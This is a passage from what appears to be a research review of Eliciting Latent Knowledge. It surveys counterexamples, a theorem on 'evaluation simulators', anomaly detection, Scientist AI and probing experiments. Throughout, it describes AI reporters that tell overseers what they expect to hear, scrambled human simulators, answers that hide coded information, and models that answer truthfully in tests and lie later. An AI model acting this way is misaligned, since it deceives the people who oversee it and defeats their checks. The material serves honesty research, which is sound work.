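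Removing the limit on cost might not solve ELK either. ARC's researchers do not consider that version of the problem solved, although they admit that its counterexamples are stranger and harder to state. People would still have a finite set of training cases and no settled way of collecting them. Even an unlimited number of people and AI assistants might never discover some of the facts that a model learns through gradient descent. A process that large might also come to contain AIs with goals of their own. ARC guesses that a method sure to work at exponentially greater cost would be about as hard to find as one sure to work at ten times the cost.

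These replies are only rough, so the objection still has some force, and the worry about finite training cases applies to almost any way of training a reporter. Nobody has shown that well-funded debate would fail to produce an honest reporter, but its success can't be guaranteed.

The argument depends as much on the demand for a guarantee as on the limit on cost. Christiano and colleagues want training that works however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn. They fear that a method that works for roughly human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to invent another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

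Someone who doesn't demand a method that works in the worst case could reasonably train a model only on easy questions and hope it also answers hard ones honestly. Experiments are a better guide to the odds of that working than the game between builder and breaker, which doesn't measure them.

### A theorem about feedback

The counterexamples are informal and each addresses one strategy, so they leave open whether a cleverer source of labels could escape them all. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with decisions and rewards added. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the AI can see that variable's value when it decides.

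Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. It is asked whether the sun was shining. The reports do not include sunshine, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the AI's decision, but the AI can make a good guess because sunshine affects the measurements. The developers have no record of sunshine either, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, and they can only reward the answer they believe to be right.

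The probabilities in the diagram can change. For example, temperatures might average 10°C in the usual reports but 20°C in reports from a hotter country. An AI is robustly capable if it adapts to every such change and always gives the answers with the highest expected reward. Suppose the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day, the AI learns of the fault, and another station checks its answers. A robustly capable AI will infer the wind from the rest of the report instead of repeating the gauge's reading. Honesty still means giving the answer the AI considers most probable. The question is when a robustly capable AI will also be honest.

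Correct feedback rewards honesty. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a football referee who is rewarded for every call that an infallible video check confirms after the match. The referee does best by making the call that seems most likely to be true. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI whose information settles the question.

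Real evaluators make mistakes, and the effect on training depends heavily on whether the AI can predict them. If evaluators get one verdict in ten wrong at random, the most probable verdict is still the truth, so the AI still does best by answering honestly. But if they call every dry day sunny, they will predictably say "sunny" on a dry day that the AI thinks was probably cloudy, and the honest answer will get no reward.

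Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make predictable mistakes like this during training, every robustly capable AI will be dishonest. It will be an evaluation simulator, which is like a human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human. The proof covers almost all cases in which the answer does not change anything else that affects the reward. It might not cover a vault whose owner cancels plans after hearing an answer.

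Better oversight might remove the predictable mistakes, and the impossibility theorem is about what happens then. It assumes that:

- the evaluators reward the answer that matches their own best guess;
- they never make a mistake in training;
- they would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training;
- the training strategy is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

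Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof compares two possible rules for scoring an answer D to a question about Y, where E is the evaluators' verdict:

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the AI observes, and 0 otherwise.

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

U and Ũ can reward different answers. Suppose the weather AI has an instrument that measures dust in the air, but the developers don't. In ordinary weather, the evaluators can always tell from the other readings whether the sun was shining. Then a volcano erupts, and ash hides the sun on a warm, dry day. The evaluators would say it was sunny, but the AI can tell from the dust that it probably wasn't. In this case, U rewards "not sunny" and Ũ rewards "sunny".

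An AI that perfectly maximises Ũ everywhere, including after eruptions, would also get a perfect score on U throughout training, because the training reports contained no ash and the two rules rewarded the same answers. A training strategy that is indifferent between capable AIs may therefore produce this one.

This step also applies to goals other than honesty. Friedl and colleagues derive it from a lemma about any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. For instance, an AI trained on an engineer's labels of whether code is correct may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct. If all the labels were right, the two will differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

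A cleverer reward scheme would not get round this, because ELK needs an AI that stays honest even when no reward depends on its answer, as Friedl and colleagues point out. Economists' methods for getting people to reveal what they privately know do depend on rewards. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer actually hands over the item. For ELK, training has to shape what the AI aims at, and the proof shows that identical behaviour in training can come from different aims.

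### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem shows only that feedback that depends solely on the AI's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. It gives no estimate of how often training would produce an evaluation simulator, so training could still usually produce an honest AI.

Indifference is also a strong assumption, because every real training process has biases, perhaps towards simpler networks or ones that need less computation. If those biases happen to favour honest AIs, ordinary training might produce one every time. But the definition concerns what the developers know, so they could claim a guarantee only if they understood the biases well enough to rule out the evaluation simulator. Developers can try to create a useful bias with regularizers, which penalise unwanted features of a network during training.

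The theorem applies only to feedback on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI. Two AIs that give identical answers in training may compute them differently, and these methods can base feedback on that difference. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for future work.

They also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question is about exactly one of those variables, which removes ontology mismatch from the problem. In one way this makes the result more worrying, because even an AI that thinks entirely in human concepts could learn to say what its evaluators believe. Someone who got around the theorem could also still face the mismatch that defeats imitative generalization.

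### Would solving oversight be enough?

The answer depends on what counts as solving it. The theorem requires only one situation in which the evaluators would be wrong. If there were none, predicting the evaluators' answers would be the same as predicting the truth, and it wouldn't matter which an AI had learned. Oversight that never failed would therefore give the owner everything they wanted from ELK.

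"Anywhere" is a demanding condition, though, because it includes every situation that a powerful planner might bring about while searching for videos that people like. Google DeepMind's standard, that feedback should be as good as if people understood all the AI's reasons, would nearly satisfy this condition if people met the standard after training as well as during it. But people who could meet it would already know whether the diamond was safe, and would need a reporter only to save them work.

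Christiano and colleagues have a more modest kind of oversight in mind, in which the assistants are honest and able but have limited resources. Some of the disagreement about whether better oversight would produce ELK may come from whether people picture this limited kind or oversight that reaches everything the AI knows.

Limited oversight would still help. It could correct predictable labeling mistakes, which can guarantee that a reporter is dishonest. It would also add harder training cases, where a reporter that merely copied an unaided person would be penalized. The owner would then have a reporter that might well be honest, but could not confirm this from its answers to questions that people can grade.

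Handing this research to automated researchers does not obviously avoid the problem. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave scalable oversight and ELK as examples of alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to failures such as deception, which already have public benchmarks. If an automated researcher proposed a way to train honest reporters, people would have to test it on questions whose answers they knew, and a method that produced evaluation simulators could pass all of those tests.

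So solving oversight in the budgeted sense would not guarantee a solution to ELK, though it might be enough in practice. For the same reason, failed oversight is less damaging than it first appears. In the hypothetical world, people can't count on assistants to teach them what the AI knows, or on imitative generalization to give them a usable picture of the world. They can still train on easy questions, have a trusted operator invent tricks and label the results, and avoid many predictable mistakes by leaving out the cases they are unsure about. They lose a supply of harder training cases, which might have made an honest reporter more likely but could not have guaranteed one.

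## Getting honest answers from a model's internals or its design

The direct translator and the human simulator can give identical answers throughout training but compute them differently. If training could favour the direct translator's method, people would not need to grade harder questions or follow the predictor's reasoning.

### Making dishonesty expensive

A regularizer tries to do this with a penalty. Instead of minimising errors alone, training minimises

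errors on the labelled questions + w × penalty,

where w is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters make the same errors, so the penalty determines which of them training prefers.

The penalty could be on computing time. The predictor has already worked out what happened to the diamond, so the direct translator only has to look it up. The human simulator has to reason from the footage as a person would, which might take much longer. But the lookup is quick only if the predictor stores the answer in a convenient form. If the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them may take longer than guessing what a person would say, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

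The human simulator's speed also depends on whom it has to imitate. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals invited from the public in early 2022, describes a simulator that imitates people with the best AI help they could ever get. Such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to select, although nobody has shown this. If scalable oversight fails, AI help stops being useful much sooner, so a reporter would only have to imitate people who understand little more than they do today, which should take less computation. A speed penalty therefore works less well in that case, even though nobody has to follow any reasoning to apply it.

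Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions, so it would work just as well with a different predictor, while a direct translator would produce nonsense with most predictors other than its own. Their counterexample is a human simulator that checks whether the predictor behaves as expected and gives useless answers if it doesn't. This reporter is specific to its predictor, so it avoids the penalty, but it still reports that the stolen diamond is safe.

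Training could also penalise the reporter for inconsistent answers, such as saying both that the diamond is in the robber's pack and that it is on the pedestal. A human simulator that handles each question separately may contradict itself and be penalised. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by basing every answer on one complete story that a person would find plausible, such as one in which nobody touched the diamond.

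### Counterexamples from the ELK prize

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal won a prize if it seemed to survive every counterexample ARC had listed. ARC then described a new counterexample for each main family of proposals.

Several entrants reasoned that a human simulator must contain a description of how people think, so access to the reporter's internals should make it easier for another AI to predict people's behaviour, such as how unsure they are about an answer. Training could penalise reporters that help with these predictions. The counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator, which does the same calculation in scrambled form. Many cryptographers believe that someone can rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it, which they call indistinguishability obfuscation.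 Adapting a reporter scrambled like this would be no easier than building a model of human behaviour from scratch. If imitating people is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than the direct translator.

Penalising easily recognised human simulators favours ones that are hard to recognise, so training could produce scrambled code even though this may seem unlikely in ordinary training.

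Other entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. If a screen perfectly hid a theft, only the direct translator's answer would change. But a reporter could choose randomly among the stories a person would find plausible, using the predictor's internal state as its source of random numbers, so its answers would vary for reasons unrelated to the theft.

To make sure the variation was informative, training could reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could then encode information in its choice of words. Allowing only yes-or-no answers and requiring consistency would make this harder, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. People could ban irrelevant questions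 like that one, but not the question of whether someone tampered with the camera, which the footage also leaves open.

Sam Marks proposed looking for sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then halves the time on each new attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe", because the tenth attempt is the first one a person wouldn't notice. Training could therefore penalise large changes in the answer when the predictor's state changes only a little. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would jump and training would penalise it instead.

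Abram Demski proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the later calculations, and asking a person whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. This brings human judgement back into the method. The counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor's state for signs of interference, interprets them as a coded description of an imaginary situation, and predicts what a person would say about that situation, so that all its answers sound plausible.

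Another proposal, similar to a hope that ARC considers common among machine-learning researchers, is to start with a very simple predictor, for which honest translation may be the easiest thing to learn. Developers could then make the predictor more capable in small steps and update the reporter at each one, so that staying honest always takes less change than becoming dishonest. This could fail if the predictor gradually acquires a second, quite different way of forecasting. The reporter would need a new translator for it, and imitating people might be easier to add. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

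These counterexamples generally assume a bad case, in which imitating people is much simpler and faster than translating. If translation is simpler in real models, a modest penalty might be enough, or training might not need one.

### Checking for the usual reason

A different approach avoids having to choose between reporters. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, asks only whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output when the model produced it for different internal causes than usual. In the SmartVault it would work like this:

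1. Collect trusted cases, in which the cameras show the diamond and people are sure it is really there.
2. Find a formal explanation of how the predictor's calculations lead it to forecast a visible diamond in those cases.
3. When the predictor forecasts a visible diamond for a new plan, check whether the same explanation covers it.
4. Flag the plan if it does not.

The forecast is a very specific pattern that needs explaining, with millions of pixels, camera views that agree with each other, and an object that looks the same from one moment to the next. One explanation is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, and real diamonds stay put. ARC instead wants an explanation based only on the network's weights and its inputs. For a predictor that simulates physics, this might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

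Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the reason is now that the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. The atoms normally stay in place because little disturbs them, whereas here the robber disturbed them enormously and happened to leave an identical arrangement behind. ARC thinks that if a robber did something that left the diamond on camera for the usual reason, it might be reasonable to say the robber hadn't stolen it.

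This is close to what narrow elicitation requires in the doppelganger case, which is to rule out the ordinary explanation when it is false. An anomaly detector would do that without anyone first having to locate "the diamond" among the predictor's concepts. But the owner would learn only that something unusual had happened, not where the diamond had gone.

To state the problem more generally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output in case x, such as how strongly it forecasts a visible diamond. Let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new case x*, the method asks how much of the difference

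f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary among the trusted cases. Ordinary anomaly detection would ask whether x* itself looks strange. But a model can handle a strange-looking case in its usual way, or handle an ordinary-looking one in an entirely new way.

ARC proposed testing the idea on a Game of Life grid of 100 by 100 cells, with one sensor at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In the trusted cases, the second sensor goes off exactly 200 steps after the first only when a single glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, has passed both. The detector has to distinguish this from two separate gliders that happen to have the right timing. ARC expected ordinary training to solve toy problems like this one, since it saw little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn there. Solving them with anomaly detection looked harder, but more likely to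 carry over to difficult cases.

### An explanation that nobody reads

This can work even if nobody understands the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Explaining why "happy" and "smile" go together in its output might take as many as 175 billion parameters. No person could follow such an explanation, but a computer might be able to search for it while training the model, and a program could then apply it to new cases. ARC thinks finding a human-readable explanation is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all.

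People would still have to trust the definition of an explanation and the program that applies it, but this requires much less of them than following the explanation itself. Similarly, a mathematician can accept a computer-checked proof that is too long to read if there is good reason to trust the checker.

ARC's plan faced three main challenges: defining "explanation" formally, finding explanations specific enough to distinguish a real diamond from a faked picture, and working out how to check whether a new case falls under an explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. It saw finding explanations as the main risk because it had no simple argument that this was possible with reasonable resources.

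ARC hoped that explaining a model would take no more work than training it. If an explanation is no bigger than the model, even a random search should find it at least as quickly. But explanations can be bigger than what they explain. For example, about 200 bits are enough to describe the rules of the Game of Life, but some correlation on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replied that a pattern like the glider can only produce a large correlation if it often appears by chance, so a search that looks at as many random cells as the model simulates should find it too. This handles the example, but ARC had not proved that it works in general or found a clear case where it fails.

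If no efficient procedure could distinguish plans that keep the diamond safe from plans that fake the picture, even perfect labels would not be enough to train a reporter. ARC points out that in a deep sense the model would not "know" it was tampering with the cameras. There would therefore be no knowledge to elicit, but the owner would still lose the diamond.

### Who decides what is a false alarm?

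Anomaly detection still depends on people. They have to know that the trusted cases contain no tampering, which they can probably do if they stick to easy cases. They also have to decide how to respond to an alarm, which is harder.

The diamond may be safe for an unusual reason. For example, a thief might arrive with a drill that never appeared in the trusted cases, and the vault might stop it in a way that never appeared there either. ARC's researchers have considered distinguishing such a defence from tampering by imagining that the vault carries out only half of its plan. Half-finished tampering could leave the diamond visible on one camera and missing on another, while half of an honest defence would let the thief take the diamond. But if the thief is also attacking the cameras, half of an honest defence could make the cameras disagree too.

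If the detector can't identify false alarms, someone has to examine the flagged plans and understand why they work, so oversight is needed again. In the hypothetical world, the owner could reject every flagged plan without understanding it, but that might leave the vault unable to respond to anything new. How much this would limit the vault depends on how often false alarms occur, and nobody can estimate that without a working detector.

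For now, researchers can test only cruder detectors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried several on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that current techniques may be useful when the stakes are low, but probably need to improve before being used when the stakes are high.

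### ARC's work since 2022

ARC has kept looking for explanations, but its approach has changed. After leaving ARC, Matolcsi wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that the hardest problem might be deciding what needs explaining. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world, so an explanation of the model has to accept that pairing as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves nicely when people ask it to" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation will not reveal whether the model behaves nicely only during tests. Trying to explain too much is also risky. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and a search for the best explanation could waste computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

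In a 2026 reply, ARC says it now hopes to explain everything that a purely computational system does, and to accept brute facts only about the data. Those facts should be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a sensible search would not adopt it as a fact about the data. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find one explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about the network. This plan is clearer and more ambitious than the one Matolcsi criticised.

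The recent results are about estimation. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture about estimators that work from the description of a computation, such as a network's weights, rather than examples of its behaviour. The conjecture is that for any type of network, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

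Such an estimator never assumes that the behaviour nobody has seen resembles the behaviour they have seen. For example, suppose we want to know whether numbers up to 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Let v(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and suppose we check m of the numbers. We could estimate the average of v in two ways:

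sampling estimate = (1/m) × the sum of v(i) over the numbers checked

mechanistic estimate = (1/2³⁰) × the sum of v(i) over the numbers checked

If 60 of 100 numbers have an even count, the sum is 20. The sampling estimate is 0.2, based on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are similar. The mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000002, based on the presumption that even and odd counts are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. Under that presumption, checking 100 numbers provides almost no information about the other billion. The presumption could be wrong, but ARC argues that the error would then have some structure behind it, which someone could point out and add to the estimate.

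This caution matters for honesty because an AI might answer truthfully in every test and lie later. Estimating honesty by sampling means assuming that the tests are typical, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to be based on what in the network causes the truthful answers.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that this can be done for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also developed fairly general methods for problems that involve averages of random products. But the networks in the paper have random weights, as they would before training. Training adds structure, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe that structure in a form an estimator can use.

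A problem like the obfuscated human simulator also arises here. If a finished network's workings could be as thoroughly scrambled as that program's, no analysis of its weights would reveal them. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This could add to the cost of training, and it would not work on a model whose training nobody had watched.

ARC hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model to reduce that estimate. It now treats mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of this plan. It has mostly set that part aside because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. *Returning to ARC* describes the agenda as a bet that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that such explanations can be found reasonably efficiently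 for neural networks. The post's author thinks the first is very likely but puts the chance of the second below 50%.

### Separating facts from what people say

If it is so hard to get honest answers out of an ordinary predictor, perhaps developers could build one that is honest from the start. The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, called Scientist AI, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Training aims at

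Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is a set of n observations, and P₀ describes what the AI should believe before seeing any of them. The predictor is "disinterested" because training never rewards it for what happens when people act on its answers.

Ordinary language models learn mostly from what people write, so they may learn what people would say instead of what is true. In Scientist AI's training data, direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts, while almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said. Such a record can be true even when the claim it reports is false. For instance, one record might state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.

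The SmartVault's owner could then ask either whether the diamond is in the vault or whether a guard would say it is. A direct translator answers the first question and a human simulator answers the second, and here the owner would choose between them by wording the question differently.

Few facts outside science are directly measured, so the predictor has to learn what the factual form means in another way. Whenever the data record that someone wrote X, training must include "X is true" as one possible cause. This trains the predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even when nobody has labelled them. Another component, the Explainer, generates further statements that could help account for the evidence. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and can average over several sets of them to improve its answer.

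This works only if the predictor comes to interpret "X is true" as people do. The paper assumes that the best explanations of the data will include facts about the world, because one fact can account for many separate reports. If a chemical has some property, for example, that explains why many laboratories report it. The paper also assumes that, with enough data and computation, the meanings learned from ordinary language will extend correctly to subjects with few direct measurements. It argues for both assumptions but treats them as premises that developers should test, for instance by checking whether the predictor responds sensibly to paraphrases and contradictions.

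These assumptions seem least secure in the cases that make ELK hard. Facts explain people's reports best when people notice the facts, but after a perfect theft, everyone will keep reporting that the diamond is safe. "The diamond is in the vault" could have come to mean "a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault", which would fit nearly all the same records. According to the paper, a second meaning like this should make the AI's model of the world more complicated and less coherent. That may be right, but it resembles the hope behind regularizers, which is that honesty will be simpler than imitation.

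In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the research, said that drift in the meanings could not be completely ruled out, and suggested tests that compare them with those of an ordinary language model. Such tests could catch large errors, but an ordinary model learned its meanings from human writing, so it could make the same mistake about a perfect theft.

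Bengio claims that, with enough data and computation, the predictor may fail to report some of its latent knowledge but will not be confidently wrong. He doesn't claim that this solves ELK, but it would let the owner reject any plan unless the predictor was confident that the chance of harm was low. As with anomaly detection, this could mean rejecting many good plans.

### A safety argument that does not need all of ELK

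The paper also argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor even if ELK remains partly unsolved. To bring about a difficult and harmful goal, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way over many questions. Bengio compares this to winning a game of Go by choosing moves at random. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and the game takes a hundred moves, the chance is

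0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Training gives no reward for steering the world, so it has no direct reason to find one of these rare predictors. The paper expresses this as a bound:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The paper groups possible predictors by how closely they match the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest increase in such a share that training could accidentally cause. The paper argues that both are small but does not measure either for a real system.

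The Go comparison is less reassuring about human simulators. A predictor that followed one simple rule, always repeating what people would conclude, could be wrong about many thefts at once without anything as unlikely as a hundred lucky moves. A planner that searched for approved plans could find and exploit these mistakes, even though the predictor wouldn't be trying to cause harm.

Friedl and colleagues, including Ward, who is also an author of the Scientist AI paper, say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. But the theorem covers only training that does not distinguish between AIs that perform equally well during it, so it doesn't refute the design. Scientist AI's training has a single target, Pₙ, which gives a probability for every question, including those that no record answers. An AI that merely imitated people would miss that target unless Pₙ matched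 their answers.

That depends partly on the starting beliefs, P₀. If they favour reading "the diamond is in the vault" as a claim about what an observer would conclude, records that fit both readings equally well will not correct this. The design therefore avoids the theorem only by relying on assumptions about starting beliefs and the meanings of words. Real training would also only approximate Pₙ.

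The design still depends on readable reasons in one respect. In its reply to the ELK objection, the paper argues that if the predictor reasoned about pursuing a goal, this should show up in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it. In the hypothetical world, people could not rely on this if there were too many statements to follow. Training also penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent, which does not require anyone to read them. But the paper accepts that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words, and neither check is certain to reveal those.

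### Can anyone reach ELK without better oversight?

All of these methods could in principle produce honest answers without anyone following the model's complicated reasoning, but they rely on other assumptions that nobody has established.

| Route | What has to be true | Where people may still need to understand reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Regularizers | Some measurable penalty costs honest reporters less than every human simulator | Helping evaluators understand more, which makes them costlier to imitate |
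| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Computers can find and apply explanations at a reasonable cost | Sorting dangerous anomalies from harmless ones |
| Scientist AI | Factual statements keep their intended meaning where people cannot check them | Auditing the Explainer's statements for hidden goals |

Regularizers would be the easiest to try, since developers could add a penalty to their existing training. But a reporter could pass every test without being honest. Scientist AI would need a new kind of training data, and developers would have to train its predictor from scratch. The paper specifies what the data-processing step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

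Mechanistic anomaly detection would do the most to make ELK independent of human understanding, because even its explanations are for computers to use. It is also the furthest from being usable, and it would tell people less than a full reporter would. That might not matter to an owner who can reject every unusual plan, but if the owner has to act on some of them, ELK could still depend on better oversight unless someone finds an automatic way to recognise harmless anomalies.

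## How honestly current models report simple facts

None of these approaches has produced a reliable reporter, but researchers have tried simpler ways of getting honest answers from existing language models. Nearly all the experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the results. They therefore give only indirect evidence about questions that nobody can check.

The SmartVault's owner could get a wrong answer about the diamond for three reasons. The model might lie, saying the diamond is on the pedestal when it has internally registered the theft. It might have missed the theft. Or the owner might be using a detector that reads the model's internals, and the detector might have picked up something other than the model's belief, such as what a guard would say. Only the lie is a failure of honesty, but the owner sees the same wrong answer in all three cases, so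 an experiment that doesn't distinguish them will give a misleading score.

### Reading answers from inside the model

Burns and colleagues introduced an early method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. It uses a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The method presents each claim twice, once marked true and once marked false. If the probe gives these versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training makes the following as small as possible:

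(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Training uses no labels, so the probe can't learn from a labeller's mistakes. But other properties besides truth fit this pattern. If the prompt describes a character with strong opinions, the character will also agree with either the claim or its negation, and a probe that tracks the character's opinion will score just as well.

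Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models that gave wrong answers in known circumstances. Using 12 datasets of two-choice questions, they trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob's rule for addition was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, tried them on Bob's, and measured

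share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the score of a probe that reproduces Bob's answers and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the correct answers. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. It still recovered 75% when it had trained only on easy questions and Bob's questions were hard. Contrast-consistent search managed 54% in that harder test, and only 15% when it learned from all the examples without labels.

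The models evidently still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one. But Bob's errors followed simple rules, and a reporter would need much more than such rules to imitate what a fooled observer would believe. The models also weren't trained to hide the information they represented.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without probes as well as labels. Their starting point is that a model trained to predict text has already learned what makes a solution correct or a reply helpful. Labels that follow such a concept should fit together, so that the model can predict each one from the others. Their method searches for a set of labels D that maximises

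U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

The method computes P(D) by summing the log probability the model assigns to each label given all the other labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), the search could score well by giving every example the same label.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then labels or relabels one example at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and sometimes one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, the model trains on the labels it produced.

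The method never saw the true answers, which Wen and colleagues took from existing datasets. On school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, it did as well as training on the correct answers. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The researchers at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they deleted the answers from their files and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code.

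One paper's most relevant test for ELK used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The model had to say which was more likely to be the man's, and the correct answers came from what the bloggers had said about themselves. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples. The model reached 80% after training on its own labels, the same as after training on correct ones, while training on the annotators' labels didn't bring out its full ability. The model therefore had latent knowledge that the annotators lacked, and a method that didn't use their labels elicited it.

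The method can find only concepts that the model already treats as natural for the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The model did no better than chance because nothing in the task indicated their preference.

As with Scientist AI, a careful observer's conclusions could be wrong and still be as consistent with each other as the truth is. It is encouraging that the method chose the truth over common misconceptions, but people have written a great deal about why those misconceptions are wrong. The method may not do as well on a theft that nobody noticed, because nobody has written about it.

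### When something is easier to find than the truth

In 2026 Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tried to make methods of this kind fail in ways they might fail in real applications. They tested prompting methods and probes on two pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some methods used no labels, some used labels for a much easier task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger, and some combined the two approaches. One was related to Wen and colleagues' method but needs less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy.

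The first tests used data with a feature more noticeable than the truth. In some mathematics problems, for example, whether a solution agreed with the user had no connection to whether it was correct. Accuracy fell for every method. Changing the tense of the sentences, which seems much less noticeable to the models, barely reduced accuracy. Most methods sorted real political statements by political leaning instead of accuracy, even though the prompt was clearly about accuracy.

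Unbalanced data had less consistent effects. People who want to catch an AI breaking rules may have few or no examples of it doing so. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, and varied the safe share of the training set from 50% to 99% and then 100%. The methods that don't use labels did badly even on the balanced set, partly because they picked up features such as length, and they often got worse as the share of malicious examples fell. But on mathematics problems, most of them worked surprisingly well even when almost none of the training solutions were correct.

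The remaining test checked whether methods are unsure when they should be. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method would be much less confident about the politics than about the mathematics, but many methods were at least as confident about the politics. One method marked every liberal answer as correct.

Combining several probes helped in some cases, as did using labels from easy questions to choose among patterns found without labels, but neither remedy worked reliably across all three challenges. In the political test, the detector had usually found a real pattern in the model, but the wrong one, so a more knowledgeable or more honest model would not necessarily have helped.

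The models are small by current standards, and the prompts did not let them reason before answering, so better models might do better. But people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail unnoticed until something went badly wrong.

### Models that believe one thing and say another

None of the models discussed so far had any reason to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on models trained to lie. The study counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false.

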